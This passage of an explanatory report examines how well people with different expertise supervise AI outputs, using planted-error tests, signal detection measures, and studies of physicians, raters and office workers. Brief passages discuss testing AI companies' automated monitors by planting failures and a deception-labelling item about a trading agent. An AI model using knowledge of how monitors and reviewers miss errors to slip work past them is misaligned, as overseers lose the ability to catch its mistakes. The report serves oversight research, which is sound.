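| Model wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues use four measures, all calculated from a table like this one. The "opportunity" is the share of all questions on which a person would correct the model (12.7%), and the "risk" is the share on which a person would replace a correct answer with a wrong one (15.5%). The other two are human accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, about 37%, and on those it got right, about 76%. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the human ones would lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, the difference between the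 risk and the opportunity. Choosing the right source every time would raise accuracy to 78.0%. On average, the automatic methods they tried for choosing between human and AI answers achieved none of that gain.

With one kind of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the questions it got right. These changes nearly cancelled out because Sonnet was right about twice as often as it was wrong. The opportunity, meaning the share of all questions that Sonnet got wrong and raters got right, shrank from 12.7% to about 7%.

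In the other kind of help, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, which on its own would have looked like a success, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

This happened on one of the deception questions. A trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three unaided raters chose the correct label, "not deceptive". The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all called the report deceptive, although they could also see the right answer. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have accepted the wrong answer despite having doubts.

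Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the drop. A study of crowdworkers also cannot show how adjacent experts would have done.

The 36.7% is how often the unaided raters were right on questions Sonnet got wrong. It is not a catch rate, because those raters never saw Sonnet's answer, and a supervisor who saw the wrong answer might do better or worse. The questions were also chosen to be hard for AI, as the researchers excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. An AI that fails a third of the time leaves people much more to correct than most AI products in daily use do.

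They also report a mistake that anyone comparing groups of supervisors could make. On one set of factual questions, the no-help condition had about seven answers per question because it included leftover ratings from an earlier round, while the other conditions had about three. A larger group's majority vote is more accurate, so working without help looked better than it was until they removed the extra ratings. A hospital would make the same mistake if it compared the majority verdict of seven emergency physicians with the reading of one radiologist.

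### Four supervisors and a thousand outputs

In this invented example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. Four supervisors each check all of them and replace any output they reject with their own answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, a supervisor who rejects a right answer always replaces it with a wrong one, although in practice some would redo the work and reach the AI's answer.

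| Supervisor | Errors caught (of 100) | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled (of 900) | Final accuracy | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Task expert | 80 | 70 | 45 | 92.5% | 2.3% |
| Adjacent expert | 45 | 30 | 36 | 89.4% | 6.0% |
| Novice | 20 | 5 | 18 | 88.7% | 8.3% |
| Overconfident adjacent expert | 45 | 30 | 135 | 79.5% | 6.7% |

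The adjacent expert catches nearly half of the errors but leaves the work slightly less accurate than before, because they fix 30 errors and change 36 right answers to wrong ones. They also replace 15 wrong answers with different wrong answers. The overconfident adjacent expert catches and fixes just as many errors, but changes so many right answers to wrong ones that accuracy falls more than ten points below the deference baseline.

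In the last column, the supervisor only accepts or rejects outputs, and someone else deals with the rejected ones. The adjacent expert accepts 864 right outputs and 55 wrong ones, so 6.0% of the accepted work is wrong, compared with 10% if nobody checks. This supervisor did slight harm when correcting the AI but is useful in this role. However, 36 of the 81 outputs they reject are right. The overconfident adjacent expert rejects 180, three quarters of them right, and whether that is tolerable depends on who has time to go through them.

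Whether correcting beats not checking also depends on how good the AI is. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its errors that the supervisor fixes, and s the share of its right answers that the supervisor spoils. Checking gains (1 − a)f and loses as, so it beats the deference baseline only if

f / s > a / (1 − a)

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 9. The task expert fixes 70% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, a ratio of 14, so their corrections raise accuracy. The adjacent expert's ratio is 7.5 and the novice's is 2.5, so their corrections lower it. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, the right-hand side would be 4, and the same adjacent expert would raise accuracy to 82.8%. If it were right 99% of the time, the right-hand side would be 99, and even the task expert would lower accuracy. In 1,000 answers, they would fix seven of the ten errors but spoil about 50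 right answers. A supervisor would presumably reject answers less often if they were told that the AI had improved and believed it.

### Telling errors apart and being ready to reject

A supervisor who rejects a lot of good work may be too ready to reject, or may be bad at telling good work from bad. Peh and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Call the catch rate H and the false rejection rate F, and let z convert each rate to its position on a standard normal curve. Then

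d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The value d′ measures how well a supervisor tells wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The criterion measures how much evidence of an error a supervisor needs before rejecting an output, so someone with a lower criterion rejects more readily. In the invented example, d′ is about 2.5 for the task expert, 1.6 for the adjacent expert, 1.2 for the novice and 0.9 for the overconfident adjacent expert.

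The overconfident adjacent expert is therefore worse than the novice at telling right answers from wrong ones, despite catching more than twice as many errors. If they had the same d′ as the ordinary adjacent expert and were only readier to reject, they would have caught about 72% of the errors while rejecting 15% of the right answers, but they caught 45%. Asking them to reject fewer answers would save some good work but would not make them better at spotting bad work.

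Peh and colleagues also give the best level of readiness. A supervisor should reject when the evidence in front of them is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = (share right / share wrong) × (value of accepting a right output + cost of rejecting one) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)

If 90% of outputs are right and both kinds of mistake matter equally, β is 9, as before. If missing a pneumonia matters nine times as much as sending a correct reading for an unnecessary second look, β falls to 1. The physician should then reject any reading that looks more like the software's errors than like its correct work, and can reasonably have a much higher false rejection rate than someone checking restaurant recommendations.

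A supervisor can catch more errors simply by rejecting more work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that oversee other AI systems, predicts that a longer record of a system's reasoning makes the overseer reject more work, including correct work, without necessarily changing d′, the measure of how well it distinguishes correct work from incorrect work. A tester who counted only the errors caught would mistake the higher catch rate for better checking.

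### Planting errors that resemble real ones

Real errors are slow to collect. If an AI is right nine times in ten, task experts have to recheck about ten outputs to find each error, and they may overlook some. Testers therefore often insert an error into an output they know is correct.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of this method outside AI. American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. The paper proposes a similar test for the staff who review the work of AI agents inside AI companies. Testers have already planted failures to find out what the companies' automated monitors miss, but according to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

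*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol for planting errors to test how AI judges chemistry results. The tester takes a verified case and changes exactly one fact, so that nothing else can explain a different verdict. The tester also includes the unchanged case, to measure how often the evaluator finds fault with sound work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific papers, with one clean copy of each paper and three altered ones. Each altered copy has only about four errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. Both designs were made for testing AI systems. When they are used to test people, different versions of the same material should go to different supervisors, because someone who had seen one version would probably recognise another.

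Lavinda also scores detection and repair separately. In one trial, ChatGPT recognised that the stated scale of an experiment was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on it. A person can do the same, so the table above has separate columns for errors caught and errors fixed.

For the X-ray test, a radiologist could confirm a batch of AI readings of past patients' X-rays and then alter some, for example by changing pneumonia to collapsed lung or deleting mention of a small nodule. Using past patients means nobody receives treatment because of an altered reading.

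Planted errors need to resemble the AI's own, or the catch rate will be misleading. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who asked an AI to write code. The platform left code that failed its tests unchanged and tried to replace code that passed with a version that ran but contained a small bug. When the bug was planted, students more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the failure was the AI's own, they more often had to rewrite the request, because the code frequently solved the wrong problem. A test using only planted bugs would therefore have overestimated how well these students coped with the AI's own failures. Students could see which test had failed in both cases, so the study measured how they repaired errors, not whether they noticed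 them.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, and they are easy to overlook when designing a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. The reviewers in that study were machines, but physicians can also miss a finding that their software doesn't mention.

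Peh and colleagues work at an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. They base their planted errors on omissions and unsupported additions, two faults that earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries. They first tried telling the model to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. They also include true statements that sound surprising, because if a test scored only the errors caught, people could do well by doubting everything.

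Even realistic planted errors probably overstate how well supervisors detect real ones. Pistillo and colleagues expect this because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Records from ordinary work can help correct for it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in AI-generated work and note whether each one surfaced during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. These records also provide real errors on which to model future planted ones.

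*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often supervisors override a machine with the machine's measured error rate. This gives an upper limit on the share of errors they catch, without planting test outputs. A supervisor who rejects one output in 200 from a system that errs once in ten is catching at most 5% of its errors, however well they do in a test. The paper also says that effective review requires a reviewer who can do the task unaided. That would exclude most adjacent experts, including the one in the invented example who nearly halved the errors in accepted work.

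### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the emergency physician catches 18 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 45%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 60%. That is enough to distinguish this physician from the invented novice, who catches 20%, and from the task expert, who catches 80%, but not from a colleague who caught 22 errors. Distinguishing a supervisor whose true catch rate is 45% from one whose true rate is 60% would take about 170 planted errors for each of them, by the usual statistical standards.

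A perfect score on a short test is also weak evidence. If a supervisor misses none of n planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Peh and colleagues use this arithmetic to bound how often an AI can pass a test question alone, but it applies here too. A physician who catches ten out of ten could still miss 26% of errors in the long run, and would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show a miss rate below 10%.

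Splitting the errors by type has the same problem. Forty planted errors divided evenly among four types give ten of each, too few to show much about whether the physician is weak on findings that the software missed. A tester who mainly cares about one kind of judgement should use most of the planted errors to test it.

A test also needs many correct outputs. When the AI is right nine times in ten, raising the share of right answers spoiled by one percentage point loses nine answers per thousand, while raising the share of errors fixed by one point gains only one. Among 40 correct outputs, the ordinary adjacent expert would reject one or two and the overconfident one about six, a difference that chance could easily erase. Among 360, the expected numbers are 14 and 54.

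Mixing the 40 planted errors with 360 correct outputs also keeps errors as rare as they are at work. If half of the test outputs were wrong, β would fall from 9 to 1 with equal stakes, and a sensible supervisor who noticed would reject more readily than usual. Their catch rate and false rejection rate would then both be higher than they are at work. Four hundred X-ray readings are too many for one sitting, but a hospital could spread them over several weeks of ordinary shifts.

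### Noticing an error without acting on it, and redoing all the work

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a planted-error test on people who were adjacent experts for at least part of the task. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. The 12 raters all had teaching experience. They scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, giving 1 to 5 for each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered its scores.

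The raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If an AI were right nine times in ten, raters with these overall rates would catch 44 errors per thousand outputs and reject 90 correct outputs.

The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping a score was often sensible, since a rater who disagreed with a planted score had no reason to move towards it. But in many workplaces the AI's answer stands unless someone changes it, so a supervisor who disagrees and does nothing lets the error through. A test should therefore record both what supervisors think of each output and what they do about it.

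The raters knew teaching better than they knew every subject, so the study also gives some evidence of what adjacent experts miss. One biology video wrongly said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy it before that stage. All 12 raters accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake. The researchers had screened out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% excludes the kind of error these raters were probably worst at catching. The test also had only 26 valid planted errors, and one researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments.

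Supervisors can also make the mistake of redoing the whole job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 task experts, who were experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had sent them back to "old habits of grading exams".

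On reflection, the graders thought it would be better to concentrate on answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students who would fail because of a harsh mark. When they designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting individual tests and included only one for finishing the task, so that nobody would feel obliged to judge every test.

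Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the graders caught, so regrading may have been the more accurate method, though it was slow. It at least produces an independent judgement, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. But regrading is riskier for adjacent experts. A computer scientist who regrades a psychology exam relies on the skill they lack most, and could reject a correct AI mark because it differs from their own.

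Redoing the AI's work from scratch can also distort a test. With no time limit, an emergency physician might read every X-ray this way and catch a larger share of the AI's errors than they could on a busy night shift, so the tester should allow only as much time per reading as the physician normally has.

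## Choosing between a task expert, an adjacent expert and a novice: the medical evidence

Medicine offers the most direct comparisons of task experts with adjacent experts, because its specialties already provide both groups and specialists can usually establish which diagnosis was right. But none of the experiments below gave task experts, adjacent experts and novices the same AI outputs, so each covers only part of the comparison.

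### Radiologists and other physicians with the same X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays online, with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two, and the two wrong cases varied at random between participants. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible findings that supported them. Participants could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a small change, or reject it and give their own.

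Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The experiment therefore tested how physicians treat advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they handle the errors a real system makes.

Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.5 points. These differences are similar, but the two groups' accuracy levels were far apart. We can calculate the levels from how many physicians rejected both pieces of wrong advice, one, or neither. Among radiologists, 28.3% rejected both and 27.5% rejected neither, so 44.2% rejected one. Their catch rate was therefore 28.3% plus half of 44.2%, or about 50%. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table.

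| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| False rejection rate | 9.5% | 24.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 80.4% | 65.9% |
| Deference baseline | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Share of accepted advice that was wrong | 15.5% | 21.6% |

The adjacent experts caught fewer errors than the radiologists and rejected correct advice more than twice as often. They would have scored nine points higher if they had accepted all eight diagnoses without reading them. The radiologists scored five points above that baseline. The overall scoring was lenient for both groups, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead. The researchers analysed the two groups separately and so did not test the difference in catch rates, but a rough 95% interval for it runs from 4 to 21 points.

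With each group treated as a single supervisor, d′ was about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the adjacent experts. Both groups needed a similar amount of evidence before rejecting advice, so the adjacent experts' main problem was telling good advice from bad. Urging them to be more sceptical would have lost more correct diagnoses than it saved. They were still of some use as a filter, since 21.6% of the advice they accepted was wrong, compared with 25% of all the advice. But they rejected 28% of the advice, and two thirds of what they rejected was right.

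The radiologists beat the baseline only because the advice was fairly poor. If the advice had been right nine times in ten, and they had caught wrong advice and rejected correct advice at the same rates, they would have scored about 86%, below the 90% for accepting everything.

Of the radiologists, 27.5% followed both pieces of wrong advice, as did 41.7% of the other physicians. The share of wrong advice followed was higher, at 50% for radiologists and 62% for the others, and 72% of the radiologists and 83% of the others followed it at least once. Gaube and colleagues call those who went wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had had an even chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would have accepted both, which is close to the observed 27.5%.

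Radiologists rated advice labelled as AI about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than advice they believed came from a colleague. The other physicians rated it about a fifth of a point lower, which could easily be chance. The label made no detectable difference to either group's diagnoses, so asking supervisors what they think of an AI may reveal little about how they will use it. Ratings also fell when the advice was wrong, by one point among radiologists and 0.4 points among the other physicians. The adjacent experts apparently noticed that something was wrong, but less clearly than the radiologists did.

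Seniority may explain some of the gap between the groups. The radiologists had practised for seven years on average, the emergency physicians for six and the internal medicine physicians for four. However, more years of practice went with higher accuracy only among the radiologists. One possible reason is that physicians in other specialties look at many X-rays but seldom learn whether they read them correctly, though the study did not test this. The physicians also worked through eight cases in 10 to 15 minutes, with no real patient at stake.

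### Marked images and other explanations

In a 2023 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave a similar task to 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians, but this time all the advice was correct. Half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians and by 3.4 points among the radiologists. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too close to establish that arrows help adjacent experts more. The radiologists had little room to improve, and on one harder case the arrows also seemed to help them substantially.

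The adjacent experts did best when they had arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. In that condition they accepted 86.8% of the correct diagnoses, close to the 88.0% among radiologists who had no arrows and believed a human had written the advice. This is encouraging for hospitals with no radiologist on duty at night, but only if the AI is almost always right.

The study could not detect overreliance because it counted a physician's answer as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who accepted every diagnosis without opening an image would have scored 100%. The arrows might have helped physicians see the abnormality or only made the advice more persuasive, and either would have raised the score.

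The researchers deliberately left out wrong advice. They wanted to test an ideal case, and they worried that with so few X-rays, a mistake or two would convince physicians that the adviser was incompetent. They think the physicians would also have followed wrong advice, partly because these physicians accepted correct advice without arrows about as often as those in the earlier experiment did. They may be right, but acceptance of correct advice is a poor guide to acceptance of wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, the radiologists accepted more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice than the other physicians did.

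In 2022, another team reintroduced wrong advice in an experiment on 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. The team used X-ray cases from the earlier research, and the advice again included six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. The physicians opened each X-ray before the advice appeared. Some then saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a typical image of the proposed disease for comparison.

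When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes gave the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time and those shown comparison images 85.3%. When it was wrong, they did so 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, too close to say that either kind of explanation was safer. Both rates are lower than the 2021 catch rates, at least partly because physicians now had to give the right diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one. Physicians shown boxes spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds compared with 23, and there was no sign that anyone slowed down when it was wrong.

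These accuracy figures combine radiologists with the other physicians, so they do not show which group the wrong advice misled more. The radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice, on a scale from −4 to 4, while the other physicians' ratings differed by only 0.4 points. This is the same pattern as in 2021.

When the AI's advice was correct, the other physicians were more accurate with boxes than with comparison images only if the AI reported high confidence, and the radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers had chosen the confidence figures at random, so a high figure was no evidence that a diagnosis was right. But the boxes were drawn more tightly when the figure was high, and the other physicians may have been responding to that.

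How often physicians resisted wrong advice also depended heavily on the case. When the AI mistook pneumonia for congested blood vessels, 24 of 45 physicians still gave the right diagnosis, but only 8 of 58 did when it mistook a broken rib for a lung nodule. An emergency physician who reliably catches errors about pneumonia could therefore be poor at catching errors about nodules.

### Physicians who resisted wrong advice about skin disease

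The X-ray experiments suggest that wrong advice easily misleads adjacent experts. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded nearly the opposite about primary care physicians, who see many skin complaints but are not dermatologists. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

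In one of the two experiments, 623 members of the public took a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, then judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI diagnosed ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered most, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. The researchers' own model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model, then wrote reasons for it, whether it was right or wrong.

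AI help raised the laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions:

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

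The explanations mostly mentioned real warning signs, but these were often only partly present or hard to see in the photograph. Someone with no medical training was unlikely to notice this. Still, the laypeople would have got 83.3% right by accepting every answer, so on average they lost more by ignoring the AI than by following it.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three diagnoses for each photograph, and the researchers focused on four diseases, including eczema and Lyme disease. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases when working alone and in about 33% with the AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient and relied on their own training.

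However, the laypeople and physicians did different tasks, and the researchers say the two experiments are not directly comparable. The laypeople had only two possible answers, so any who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a right one. A physician who follows the AI's wrong advice may only be replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves their accuracy unchanged. This happens if the patient has eczema and the physician first suspects ringworm, then accepts the AI's suggestion of psoriasis. The physicians' accuracy also had little room to fall, because their initial diagnoses were wrong almost nine times in ten.

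The physicians also made limited use of the AI when it was right. For the four main diseases, copying every AI answer would have scored 80%, but the physicians scored 33%. These averages imply that when the AI was right, physicians put the correct diagnosis first only about 40% of the time. They may therefore have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to put any advice ahead of their own opinion. Still, the right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, up from 16% without the AI. Many of them seem to have kept their own diagnosis first and listed the AI's below it.

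In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation of the difference between the groups. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas laypeople use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is a plausible account of how people read explanations. But the clinicians' initial diagnoses in this experiment were usually wrong, so it is less clear that checking the AI against those diagnoses protected them.

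A fairer test of experience compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

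That definition is flawed when the task is this hard. Each person saw only two or three wrong AI answers, and many would have got all of those photographs wrong even without seeing the AI's answer. The students may have looked more deferential partly because they knew less about skin disease. They also had some medical training, so they were not novices. The comparison shows what further training and practice add, but not how an adjacent expert compares with a layperson.

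Dermatologists, who would have been the task experts, took part in neither experiment, but other research gives a rough idea of how they perform. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. The images and scoring differed from those in the lay experiment, so these figures can't stand in for the missing dermatologist results. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which an AI model did better than readers with less than three years' experience but worse than experts with more than ten. Nobody in that study was supervising the AI, but the results suggest that only the most experienced readers can count on being better at the task than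 the AI they check.

Working from photographs also put the primary care physicians at a disadvantage they would not have in a clinic, because they had no patient history and could not examine the patient. The history and examination are the sources of information an adjacent expert is best placed to use.

### General and specialised radiologists

Radiologists with different specialties can also be adjacent experts to one another, since one who reads brain scans all day has little recent practice with the abdomen. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation,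 a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

Step-by-step arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two formats raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be chance. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list followed its wrong first choice 63% of the time when the accompanying explanation was sound and 80% of the time when the explanation was unsound.

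Spitzer and colleagues think that five named options may create an illusion of completeness, so that radiologists stop looking for a sixth. But GPT-4 was wrong about only four cases in the step-by-step format, five in the plain format and seven in the list format. The rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice are therefore based on only a few cases, which differed between the formats, and the step-by-step group had better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step argument no longer had a clear advantage. All groups of radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone, so these task experts would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its advice.

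The comparison of general with specialised radiologists provides limited evidence about adjacent experts. The researchers scored 57 general radiologists on all 20 cases and 66 specialised ones only on cases in their own subspecialty. Both groups did better with step-by-step arguments than with lists, which suggests that a useful format helps specialists as well as generalists. But the results do not show whether specialists catch more errors, because the two groups' scores came from different sets of cases and at least 22 participants, who could tick more than one specialty, belonged to both groups.

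Since every radiologist read all 20 cases, the same data could be used to compare each specialist's catch rate inside and outside their subspecialty. This would be a better comparison because it would keep general ability and attitudes to AI constant. But with so few wrong diagnoses, the experiment would need many more cases to give a clear answer.

### How the two expectations hold up

If partial knowledge gives partial protection, adjacent experts should do worse than task experts and better than novices. There is good evidence from X-rays that they do worse than task experts. Internal medicine and emergency physicians caught fewer errors than radiologists, rejected more correct advice, and gave good and bad advice more similar ratings.

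The evidence that adjacent experts do better than novices is much weaker. Primary care physicians lost less accuracy to wrong advice than laypeople did, but the physicians' accuracy on their task had little room to fall. The medical students' results give some reason to think that more training helps, though the students were already partly trained. None of these experiments included task experts, adjacent experts and novices together, so none shows adjacent experts falling between the other two groups on any single measure.

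None of these studies shows adjacent experts doing worse than novices either, but they could hardly have done so, because no layperson read the X-rays or tried the physicians' skin task. If adjacent experts do worse than novices anywhere, it is most likely because they reject correct advice. The internal and emergency physicians rejected a quarter of the correct diagnoses, and the primary care physicians usually ranked something else above the AI's correct answer. A novice with no opinion of their own has less reason to disagree. A novice who accepted all the advice in the 2021 experiment would have scored 75%, compared with 66% for the average internal or emergency physician, but would have caught no errors.

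The rival view is that partial knowledge makes people more confident without helping them catch errors. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may still doubt it, so following wrong advice is not evidence of overconfidence. The X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues asked physicians how sure they were, but on a scale from 1 to 7, where a 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

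The confidence ratings from these studies do not fit the rival view well. In the 2023 study, the internal and emergency physicians were less accurate than the radiologists and about 0.7 points less confident. Arrows on the image raised their accuracy but barely affected their confidence. In the 2021 study, both groups were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the adjacent experts had some sense of when the advice had misled them.

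On skin disease, the primary care physicians had much less sense of when they were right when they worked alone. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. It rose to 0.49 with language-model explanations, although these improved accuracy less than the AI's answer alone did. Among laypeople, the same kind of explanation weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. The low figure for physicians working alone is partly due to the task, since a correlation is hard to detect when nearly all the answers are wrong. A correlation also cannot show whether the physicians were too confident overall.

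These studies therefore did not test whether adjacent experts are more overconfident than novices, although many physicians in them followed wrong advice.

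## Supervising AI in office work and software

In the medical experiments, physicians received a finished diagnosis and decided what to do with it. Office workers and programmers usually tell the AI what to produce, then edit and approve the result. A gap in their knowledge can therefore weaken both the request and the review, because someone who doesn't know that a requirement exists won't ask the AI to meet it or check whether it did.

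Many people now use AI for work outside their own specialty. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft and found that 36.9% described taking on work previously beyond their reach.

### Writing articles at a trading firm

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of supervisor on the same task. They ran an experiment with 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website. The task experts were 12 of these web analysts. The adjacent experts were 26 marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did but had not written such articles. The novices were 40 technology specialists (software developers and data scientists) with no background in marketing or writing.

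Each person outlined an article, choosing its headings, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly assigned some people to use IG's own generative AI tools and the others to work without them. Graders scored the results from 1 to 5, judging the articles on clarity and writing competence with a scoring chart from IG's head of research.

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
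|---|---|---|---|
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article without AI | Highest of the three | Below the analysts | About 3.4 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | About 3.4 |

The outline scores come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), which gives no exact unaided article scores for the analysts or marketers. It reports that the technology specialists' articles scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, but *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as the score with AI. On either account, AI made almost no difference to the quality of their articles, which scored about half a point below those of the other two groups. Across all the groups, AI cut the average time for an outline from 63 minutes to 23, and for an article from 87 minutes to 22.

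Without AI, the marketing specialists produced no better outlines than the technology specialists, even though their own work was closer to the task. With AI, all three groups did about equally well. The marketers' background seems to have mattered only when they turned an outline into an article with the AI's help. Olga Pirog, who formerly led data and AI transformation at IG, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers knew what good content looked like but had no experience of writing it.

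### Why the technology specialists fell behind

The researchers interviewed the participants to find out why the groups differed. An outline follows a template, so even a newcomer can see whether the AI's suggestions are reasonable. Writing an article requires many small decisions about tone, emphasis and what readers will respond to. The marketers shared the analysts' ideas about how to attract customers, and Rand says they were also better at finding the information they needed and using it to fill gaps.

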